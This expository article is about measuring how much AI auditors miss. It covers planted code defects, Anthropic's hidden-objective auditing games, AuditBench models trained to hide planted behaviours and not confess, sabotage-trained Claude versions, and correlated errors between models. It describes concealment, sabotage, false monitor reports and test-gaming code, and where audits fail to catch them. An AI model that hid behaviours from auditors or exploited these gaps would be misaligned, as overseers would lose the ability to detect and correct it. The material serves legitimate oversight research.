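A stronger test would plant defects from sources other than Claude's findings, such as failures of the running system or problems that human reviewers had noticed. Calboreanu could also have given the real AEGIS files to the other three vendors' models after the clean ninth round. He didn't, and he accepts that the risk of shared blind spots in AEGIS itself remains.

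### Disagreement over which defects are important

Mills's formula counts every defect equally. A post on DevelopSense, a website about software testing, objects that one tester may find many small problems and another a few critical ones, so an estimate of the number of remaining bugs may not reflect how serious they are. An estimate of how many important defects remain therefore depends on the severity grades, and the AEGIS study shows how unsettled those grades can be.

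A panel of four models, one from each vendor, regraded 18 of the AEGIS defects, and Calboreanu took its most common answer. That answer matched his severity grade for 13 of the 18 defects (72%) and his category for 15 (83%).

Those percentages look fairly close, but some agreement comes from luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

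A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.80 for category, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.00, and 0.46 for severity, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.81. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 16% for category and about 49% for severity. There are only three severity grades, and Calboreanu had rated most of the defects medium, so two graders who used "medium" freely would often agree by chance.

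The interval for severity is so wide that the true agreement could be excellent or almost nil. The calculation also counts a disagreement between medium and high as much as one between low and high, so giving partial credit for near misses would raise the result. But the second grader was a panel of four models, including a Claude model, and no human regraded anything. If the models judge what matters in similar ways, their agreement with Calboreanu doesn't show that the engineers who run AEGIS would grade the same way.

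The same difficulty arose with the planted defects. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Grok always gave the defects they found the severity in the answer key, but Claude did so only 57% of the time. Grading a serious defect as low-severity can matter as much as missing it when the loop ignores low-severity findings, as the security audits of the Linux programs did, because the loop can then stop despite the defect.

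Only one of the five planted defects, the mismatch between lanes, was rated high severity in the answer key. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Grok found it in every run, and Claude found it in two runs out of three. The panel therefore tested each model on only one important defect. To show a recall of at least 95% on important defects, a tester would need a model to find 59 out of 59, with some agreement beforehand on which defects count as important.

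## Planting hidden behaviours in models to test the agents that audit them

A defect in an AI model can't be traced to a file and line number. If a chatbot flatters its users, the cause lies in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can point to the one that is wrong. The auditor has to talk to the model, observe its behaviour and, where the developer allows it, study its training data or internal activity. A tester can still plant a defect, but only by training the model.

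In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a certain trait, and usually also trains it not to admit to the trait. Auditors who don't know what the trait is then investigate the model, and the first team compares their answers with the trait it planted.

### A model trained to please its grader

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game with human auditors. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that scores the chatbot's answers to imitate human judgement. The team planting the hidden behaviour invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, through specially written documents, that reward models make these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit mistakes outside those 47. The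 only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is that the model had learned they score well, so the team was confident it had planted a general aim of pleasing reward models. By default the model readily admitted this aim, so the team also trained it not to.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After exploring the model freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours as a clue and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviours to errors in reward models and identify all 52.

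Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it. The best team found those documents with 90 minutes of work by one researcher, using a sparse autoencoder, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Anthropic later found that searching the training data by meaning, with the same query, brought up the documents just as well, although the team's result had at first looked like extracting a secret from inside the model.

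The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed, and any auditor without that data is in the same position. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from one game with four teams, and points out that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault. In the game, those documents existed only because the planting team had used them to plant the aim. The three successful teams therefore showed that they could trace how someone had planted a trait, but it's unclear how well they would have recognised one that developed through ordinary training.

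### Agents that play the game repeatedly

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. A tester can restart an agent from the same state many times and measure how often it succeeds. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on three auditing agents. It said the two main difficulties with auditing models were the amount of human time audits take and the uncertainty about whether they caught everything.

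The first agent, the investigator, could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the reward-model game in 13% of single runs. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, much as the library's agent might keep checking dates and never check the fines.

Anthropic dealt with this by running many investigators in parallel and having an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the solve rate to 42%. Separate runs help because a bad first guess in one doesn't influence the others, but they help less if every run makes the same bad guess. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time with four runs and about 75% of the time with ten. Unlike the 42%, these percentages don't account for having to pick the right answer out of the wrong ones, which auditors in a real audit must do without knowing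 the answer beforehand.

The 42% success rate may still be too high an estimate for other models, because Anthropic used this game both to develop the agent and to test it, although it took measures against overfitting. Even at 42%, the agent misses the planted aim more often than it finds it, so its failure to find a hidden aim would be only weak evidence that a model has none.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named, such as excessive agreement with users. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. The failures were mostly in a few subtle or rare behaviours. For those, running the agent again would probably not help much, as with a code auditor's blind spots. The agent is also given a description of what to look for, so the 88% figure measures its ability to confirm a suspicion.

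The third agent looks for unspecified problems by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. If those ten were a random sample of the behaviours that matter, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's recall would be 35% to 93%. To find those 7, the agent had to produce many possibly worrying conversations that a human must read, so the findings in the final report also depend on the reader.

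### Fifty-six models with fourteen planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of test models by planting 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One version agrees with users who are wrong, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and a fourth defends the dignity of inanimate objects.

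The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which testers had observed it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of answers that reveal nothing, while KTO also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession produced 56 models.

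When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they reported that anti-confession training with KTO had greatly reduced confessions. Models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training and about 2% after it. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each target until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), and then had to submit up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model judged whether any of the guesses was right. The agent audited each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

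All 13 tool sets included ordinary conversation with the target model. Three of the additional tools have the target produce something other than a normal answer. *Text completion* drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text, *user sampling* has it write the user's next message, and *prefilling* supplies the first words of its answer. In the scaffolded form of these tools, a second model writes many varied prompts, sends them all to the target and gives the agent the results.

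| Added to ordinary conversation | Audits in which one of the guesses was right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| One of these three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

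The March announcement gave about 37% for the agent without extra tools, and the figures in the table come from the paper's current version.

Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier, and because wrong guesses aren't penalised, the score measures recall but not precision. An agent that put flattery on every list would get credit for every model with planted flattery, even if it had never seen the model flatter anyone. The agent's instructions also said that there was a planted behaviour to find, and all 56 targets had one. The scores therefore can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a sound model, or how often it would wrongly declare a faulty one sound.

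The results behind the 35.5% average also differed greatly between behaviours. Without extra tools, the agent found the planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but the planted deference to users in only 17 of 64. It rarely found the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. On one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 audits. If 1 in 16 is its true rate, it would need 47 audits for a 95% chance of finding the behaviour at least once. With scaffolded text completion, the same agent found it in 15 of 16. For this behaviour, giving the agent a better tool helped far more than repeating the audit many times would have, but testers can see that only because they know which behaviour was planted.

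### Why an agent can have the evidence and miss the behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by applying each tool to the models and asking a judging model whether the output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

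Agents underuse tools and often use them badly. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available without scaffolding, the agent never called it. With scaffolding, text completion reliably exposed some behaviours in the models trained on documents, but agents that had to operate the tool themselves found those behaviours in only about 15% of audits. When agents used prefilling, for example, they tended to supply opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to decide how many prompts to try or how much to vary them.

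Noisy tools can also distract an agent from an approach that works. Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing agent, expands short instructions into long conversations with a model, and its default instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these audits, their questions tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that other agents almost never raised. They found the planted deference to users more often than agents without the summaries (in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17) but found the concern for animal welfare much less often (37, compared with 60). Honesty steering did more harm, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agents pursued them.

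The remaining cause is that agents fail to get from the evidence to the right explanation. One planted behaviour was to write programs that pass only the given tests and present them as full solutions. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the planted behaviour, but the agents mistook it for a desire to please the user.

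A judge who knows the answer only has to check whether the evidence fits it, while the agent has to think of the answer first. Someone who knows that the town library's program lacks a cap on fines will see the problem in a record of a forty-euro fine, but an auditor who doesn't know this may just see a large fine for a late book. So a list of everything an auditor looked at doesn't reliably show what it would have noticed.

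Better agents may narrow the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Haiku 4.5 was never Anthropic's strongest model, and later models are more capable at long tasks. The figures in the table are best read as a comparison of tools used by one agent.

### How the planting method changes the score

Averaged over all the tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest models to audit, which had learned them from documents and then had the milder anti-confession training. It identified 22.2% in the hardest models, which had learned them from conversations and then were trained with KTO. Both groups have the same 14 behaviours and the same base model, so the difference comes from the training.

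This makes it hard to give a single recall figure. Suppose the agent has found four real behaviours in a new model. By the formula for planted errors, it has probably missed about four more if its recall is 51.3%, but about 14 more if its recall is 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods best matches how hard future models will be to audit.

How well the best tool works also depends on how the behaviour was planted. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% with the milder anti-confession training and 82.6% with KTO. Those models had learned their behaviour from texts that describe it, so it isn't surprising that asking them to continue a text makes them reproduce the description. On the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool raised the agent's success by more than 2.1 percentage points,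 and 9 of the 12 lowered it.

The special treatment of Anthropic researchers is a similar case. Scaffolded user sampling, which asks a model to write a user's message, exposed this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the models with the milder training. It worked because the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, like users in the planted training conversations. As in the game with the human teams, the auditors succeeded by finding traces of the planting. A behaviour that emerged from ordinary training on a huge mixture of texts might not leave such a compact trace, and Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation.

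Tuning the tools may have widened the difference between the groups. Sheshadri and colleagues developed them on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder anti-confession training, so the tools may suit those models better than the ones trained with KTO. But the agent without extra tools also did better on the document-trained models with the milder training (40.2%) than on average, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

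### Checking that the planted behaviour is present

Training a hidden behaviour into a model is less certain than planting an error in a program, where the tester can open the file and see it. The model may learn the behaviour weakly, or show it only in situations that rarely arise. If the auditor then finds nothing, the tester records a miss, although there may have been very little to find.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their Llama models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour. Every model showed the behaviour more often than Llama did without the training. This is a fairly weak test, because a model that went from showing the behaviour in 10% of scenarios to 20% would pass.

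Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a higher bar. To test a new auditing method on AuditBench models, they first screened 13 of the smaller versions, which Sheshadri and colleagues had built on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, against two criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its stated behaviour on more than 50% of prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than plain Qwen3-14B, by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 met both criteria.

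The six that failed included the models with planted flattery, deference to users and loyalty to Russia. Some of the six may have the planted behaviour and have failed because of how the screen measured it. An ordinary model also flatters people, so a 20-point margin over it is hard to reach. The loyalty to Russia was meant to be subtle, but the judging model scored answers on whether their conclusion favoured the Russian state, so a slight slant would have scored low.

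Even so, the result matters for measuring recall, because a tester who assumes every behaviour was planted successfully will count failed plantings as the auditor's misses. Suppose an agent audits 13 such models and finds six of the behaviours, for a recall of 46%. If only seven models really have their behaviour and the six are among them, the agent's recall is 6 of 7, or 86%.

These percentages can't be applied directly to AuditBench's main results, which come from the larger Llama models. The default agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion in the Llama models, so both behaviours were clearly present. But the screened Qwen models were trained on conversations and then with KTO, the combination that was hardest to audit among the Llama models. Some of that difficulty could come from weakly planted behaviours. Applying the same two criteria to the Llama models would help show whether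 it does.

Kane and colleagues were testing a method that involves training the model rather than questioning it. They train a small share of its adjustable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%, on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how readily the model picks it up. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form tends to learn it faster than one that doesn't.

They first tried the partial training on five small models that misbehaved only when their instructions contained a certain cue, each paired with a sound model. Ten methods of getting the models to disclose their misbehaviour failed to distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones, but the partial training distinguished them in every pair. It also distinguished the seven AuditBench models from plain Qwen3-14B, although the screen had limited the test to models with a clear-cut behaviour.

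They then tested the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. In longer conversations, Google's Gemma 3 27B sometimes writes as if in distress, and Qwen3.6 sometimes falsely claims to have run code. The method picked out both. At 5% of parameters, for instance, Qwen3.6's score for false claims about running code was 64% of its score with full training. The equivalent figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive earlier search had found in the model.

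This is encouraging evidence about real behaviours, which most auditing games lack. But the auditor has to supply examples of the behaviour, so somebody must already suspect it. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. Until they do, a negative result is only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

### Three saboteurs that did not hide

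*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes an experiment closer to the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. Anthropic researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training. The saboteurs were overt, meaning that nobody had trained them to make their sabotage hard to detect during an audit.

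An internal version of Petri audited the five models using the settings of a real audit, generating about 2,100 conversations from some 700 starting instructions. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results and classify each model. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time.

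Unlike AuditBench, this game included models without sabotage training, so it also tested for false alarms. The researcher raised none, though he found some warning signs that a real audit would have followed up. In one conversation, one of these models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

The agent without the human did much worse. Its overall report and its average scores exposed only the saboteur with the most extreme training, although the agent had found evidence against the other two. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this information didn't make it into the overall report. Treutlein and colleagues think it may have been lost among many unrelated instances of bad behaviour, which the two sound models also showed.

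A few serious cases barely change an average. Suppose 20 conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2. The average is then about 2.08, compared with 2 if those 20 had also scored 2. The human found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Anyone who reads only an agent's closing statement may therefore miss defects that the agent recorded along the way. Keeping the individual findings is an easy safeguard against this.

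Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less than any of the five models. So serious faults can be easier to see when there are fewer ordinary ones.

Anthropic trained the audited models in this test, built the auditing agent and supplied the human auditor, Samuel Bowman, who was one of the paper's lead authors and does similar work in the company's real audits. Anthropic also ran the reward-model game and the tests of the three 2025 agents, again mostly to evaluate its own methods. AuditBench is a partial exception because its target models came from Meta and Alibaba, though researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme did most of the work.

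Bowman didn't know which models were saboteurs, which guards against wishful grading. The test could still have been too easy, because Anthropic also chose what to plant and how. To its credit, Anthropic published unflattering results about its agents, including the two saboteurs that the agent missed when working alone. The release of AuditBench's models also let Kane and colleagues, most of them from other organisations, discover how many of the models failed a stricter check. Outsiders can't repeat the saboteur test in the same way, because it relied on records of Anthropic's internal work.

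The success with overt saboteurs doesn't carry over to models that conceal what they do. Overt sabotage leaves evidence that a person can recognise in a single conversation, such as a deleted folder or a stated plan to cause harm. If 1% of 2,100 conversations contain such evidence, the auditor has about 21 chances to notice it. But running more conversations of the same sort doesn't help if the model never does anything incriminating during the audit.

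The models in AuditBench and the reward-model game came closer to concealing their behaviour, but they had learned only to avoid admitting it and still showed it in the right circumstances. Treutlein and colleagues say future tests should cover models trained to hide their misconduct and models that can tell an audit from real use. They also warn that some of the explicit statements of intent in their test may have resulted from how they trained the saboteurs.

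Deliberately poor work would be even harder to detect, because each instance could pass for an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare a model's average performance over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their current agents do effectively.

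## Whether models from different developers make the same mistakes

A second auditor helps only if it finds defects that the first one misses. Suppose two auditors each have 80% recall, so each misses 20% of the defects. If their misses are independent, both overlook 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the defects. If they miss the same defects, the pair still misses 20%.

Real pairs probably fall somewhere between. The correlation between two auditors' misses, written ρ, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. If the auditors miss shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ of the defects, the share that both miss is

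*q*₁*q*₂ + ρ√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

The two auditors with 80% recall both miss a fraction 0.04 + 0.16ρ of the problems, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That fraction is 4% if their misses are uncorrelated and doubles to 8% at a correlation of 0.25.

Calboreanu's four-vendor panel made too few mistakes on the five planted defects to estimate ρ. Better estimates come from tasks that produce thousands of errors to compare, such as writing programs and answering exam questions. The oldest evidence is about human programmers.

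### Separately written programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that the majority produce. How much this helps depends on whether the teams make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

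Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they trusted.

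Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, they would have coincided on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The test statistic was about 100, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

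One shared fault was in a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson blame a weak grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so working at different universities didn't keep programmers from making the same mistakes.

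Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment hadn't followed the method properly. They criticised its "casual programming process", small scale and weak testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. They added that the critics had never tested for independence. A NASA-led group had tested for it in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, using 20 programs developed by a method close to the critics' own, and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

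That is a good answer to the charge of poor quality. The programs' small size, only a few hundred lines, remains a limitation, although the critics' own program wasn't large either. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that failures weren't independent for this one problem, and never said extra versions were useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It paired each of 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each of three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on the million inputs.

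The other programs' failures coincided on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. This comparison understates how similar most of the programs' failures were, because one program that failed more than 10,000 times accounts for about three quarters of the expected 115. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, failures coincided on 419 inputs, compared with about five expected.

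Most of this came from one mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They should use the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs from different agent systems made this same mistake. In 158 pairs of programs from different systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

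Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most groups of three had no failures, but the worst groups failed on 419 inputs. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those shared by two or three.

### A measure of how alike two models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure that subtracts this agreement, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

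CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates the two kinds of agreement differently. A language model gives each option in a multiple-choice question a probability. For each question, observed agreement multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The result is then an average over all questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *k* options, it is

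*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always with complete certainty, and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 72 questions, only one is right on 16, and both are wrong on 12. They choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 12. They agree on 72 + 9 = 81 questions, so observed agreement is 0.81. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653. CAPA is then (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. Independent models would score 0, and models that always gave the same answers would score 1.

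If the two models had chosen different wrong options on all 12 questions, CAPA would fall to 0.19. Treating different wrong answers as disagreement makes sense for comparing models' reasoning, but in an audit, a defect that both models overlook stays in the program even if their wrong answers differ. CAPA can therefore be low for a pair of models that often fail together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that the same CAPA can correspond to very different underlying correlations, depending on how often the models are right.

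### Judges that accept mistakes they would have made

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models as judges. Nine models graded other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers calculated CAPA from multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine judge models gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of the higher scores are deserved, because a model that resembles a good judge is likely to be good itself. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for every judge. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from a small model in its own family and 67% from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama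 model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% correct, compared with 41%).

Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters favouring candidates like themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler mechanism in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used one model's answers as the answer key to grade the others, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

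An auditor that shares its builder's assumptions, as with the library's uncapped fines, could accept faulty code in the same way. Goel and colleagues caution that their result is a correlation. Showing that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that well.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

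Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the better models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the rise.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 350 models, most of them from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

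| | HELM (Stanford) | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong option when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if each picked a wrong option at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if both come from the same developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both share a base architecture | no data | 7.6 points |
| Increase if one model's accuracy is one standard deviation higher | about 5.5 points | about 1.4 points |

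Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong, not the share of all their mistakes that they have in common. Random picking is also a low standard of comparison, because exam writers try to make wrong options tempting and even students working independently would often choose the same one.

The lower rows are more useful to someone choosing a second auditor. On HELM, a change of developer affected how often models made the same mistakes less than a fairly ordinary difference in accuracy did. Models from different companies may also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

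These models are all out of date, but newer ones show the same tendency. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The three were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. This makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, by a standard formula, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56). Across the six frontier models in the study, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

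Frontier models' mistakes were much less correlated with those of small open models, at 0.07 on average. If these figures carried over to auditing, a weak second auditor could be more useful than a strong one. Two auditors with 80% recall and a correlation of 0.56 would both miss about 13% of the defects. If the second auditor instead had 60% recall and a correlation of 0.07 with the first, both would miss about 9%. The weak auditor would probably raise more false alarms, though. In the experiment, a majority vote of all six frontier models and five small ones was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than a vote of the three best (93.3%).

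The figure of 0.56 may be too high. Hossain and colleagues count a judge as wrong when it disagrees with the dataset's label, so when a label is wrong, three judges that answer correctly will all be counted as wrong. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes a real mistake on 4% of the pairs. Each judge would then disagree with the labels about 8% of the time, as the judges in the study did, and the wrong labels alone would make their apparent errors correlate at 0.46.

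Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, which barely changed the correlation. But they report that test for a group of weaker judges that were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels mattered less than they would for the frontier judges. People could reread the pairs on which all three frontier judges disagreed with the label, which would show how much of the 0.56 comes from shared mistakes rather than bad labels.

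Programming tasks depend less on labels, because a tester can run the code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. About two thirds of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. A vote among three programs gave 43% of the improvement expected from independent failures, but only 27% when the same model wrote all three. Changing the model helped much more than changing the prompt.

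But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, which seems to contradict the other two studies. The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, weren't the strongest of 2026. Nogueira and colleagues also measured whether two faulty programs for the same problem failed the same tests, while Goel and colleagues measured whether two models got the same questions wrong. Two strong models could both fail to solve a problem but write programs that break on different inputs. When Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty programs, they found that different patterns of failure often had the same root cause.

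### From exam questions to missed defects

Given these results, 4% is a poor guess for the share of problems that two auditors with 80% recall would both miss, even if the auditors come from different developers. The results aren't enough to tell whether the right figure is 6% or 16%.

A model taking an exam is given each problem, but a model doing an audit also has to decide where to look. Two models may search in different places, which would make their audit misses less alike than their exam mistakes. But if both follow the same checklist, they may skip the same places.

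The multiple-choice format can itself create patterns in models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, mostly in one small Llama model. This preference has no counterpart in an audit, where there are no lettered options to choose from.

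Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question still has a one-in-four chance of guessing it. In a large group, at least one model will nearly always guess right. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) posed graduate-level science questions without options, and all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. An auditor can seldom find a defect by guessing, so tests with written answers are probably a better comparison for auditing.

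Errors in written answers and estimates are also strongly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Switching models therefore reduced the correlation, but choosing one from another family made no clear difference. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average. Part of that correlation must come from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

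With three or more auditors, knowing the exact correlation between each pair isn't enough to work out how many defects they all miss. For example, three auditors might check work that has four defects. If the first misses defects 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4, nobody finds defect 1. If the third misses 2 and 3 instead, each auditor still misses two defects and each pair still shares exactly one miss, but together they find all four.

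Chen observed this in 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

The direct way to measure ρ for auditing is to give two auditors the same planted defects and count the ones that both miss. The better the auditors are, the more defects this requires. If each missed 5% of the defects independently, both would miss only one in 400, so a tester who planted 100 would most likely see no shared misses. Butler and Finelli raised a similar difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that when programs almost never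 fail, experiments cannot establish that separately written versions fail independently.

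## Experiments with a second model as reviewer

In October 2026 Song published an experiment in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google searched the same texts for planted errors and listed what they found. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a second model correct programs written by the first and measured whether they improved. Using a second model helped in Song's experiment, but in the code review experiment it made the programs better or worse depending on which model had written them.

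### Thirty artifacts and ten kinds of review

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. The same model then planted one error of each of five types in every artifact. The types included factual errors, contradictions and omissions. Of the 150 errors, 30 were critical, 60 major and 60 minor.

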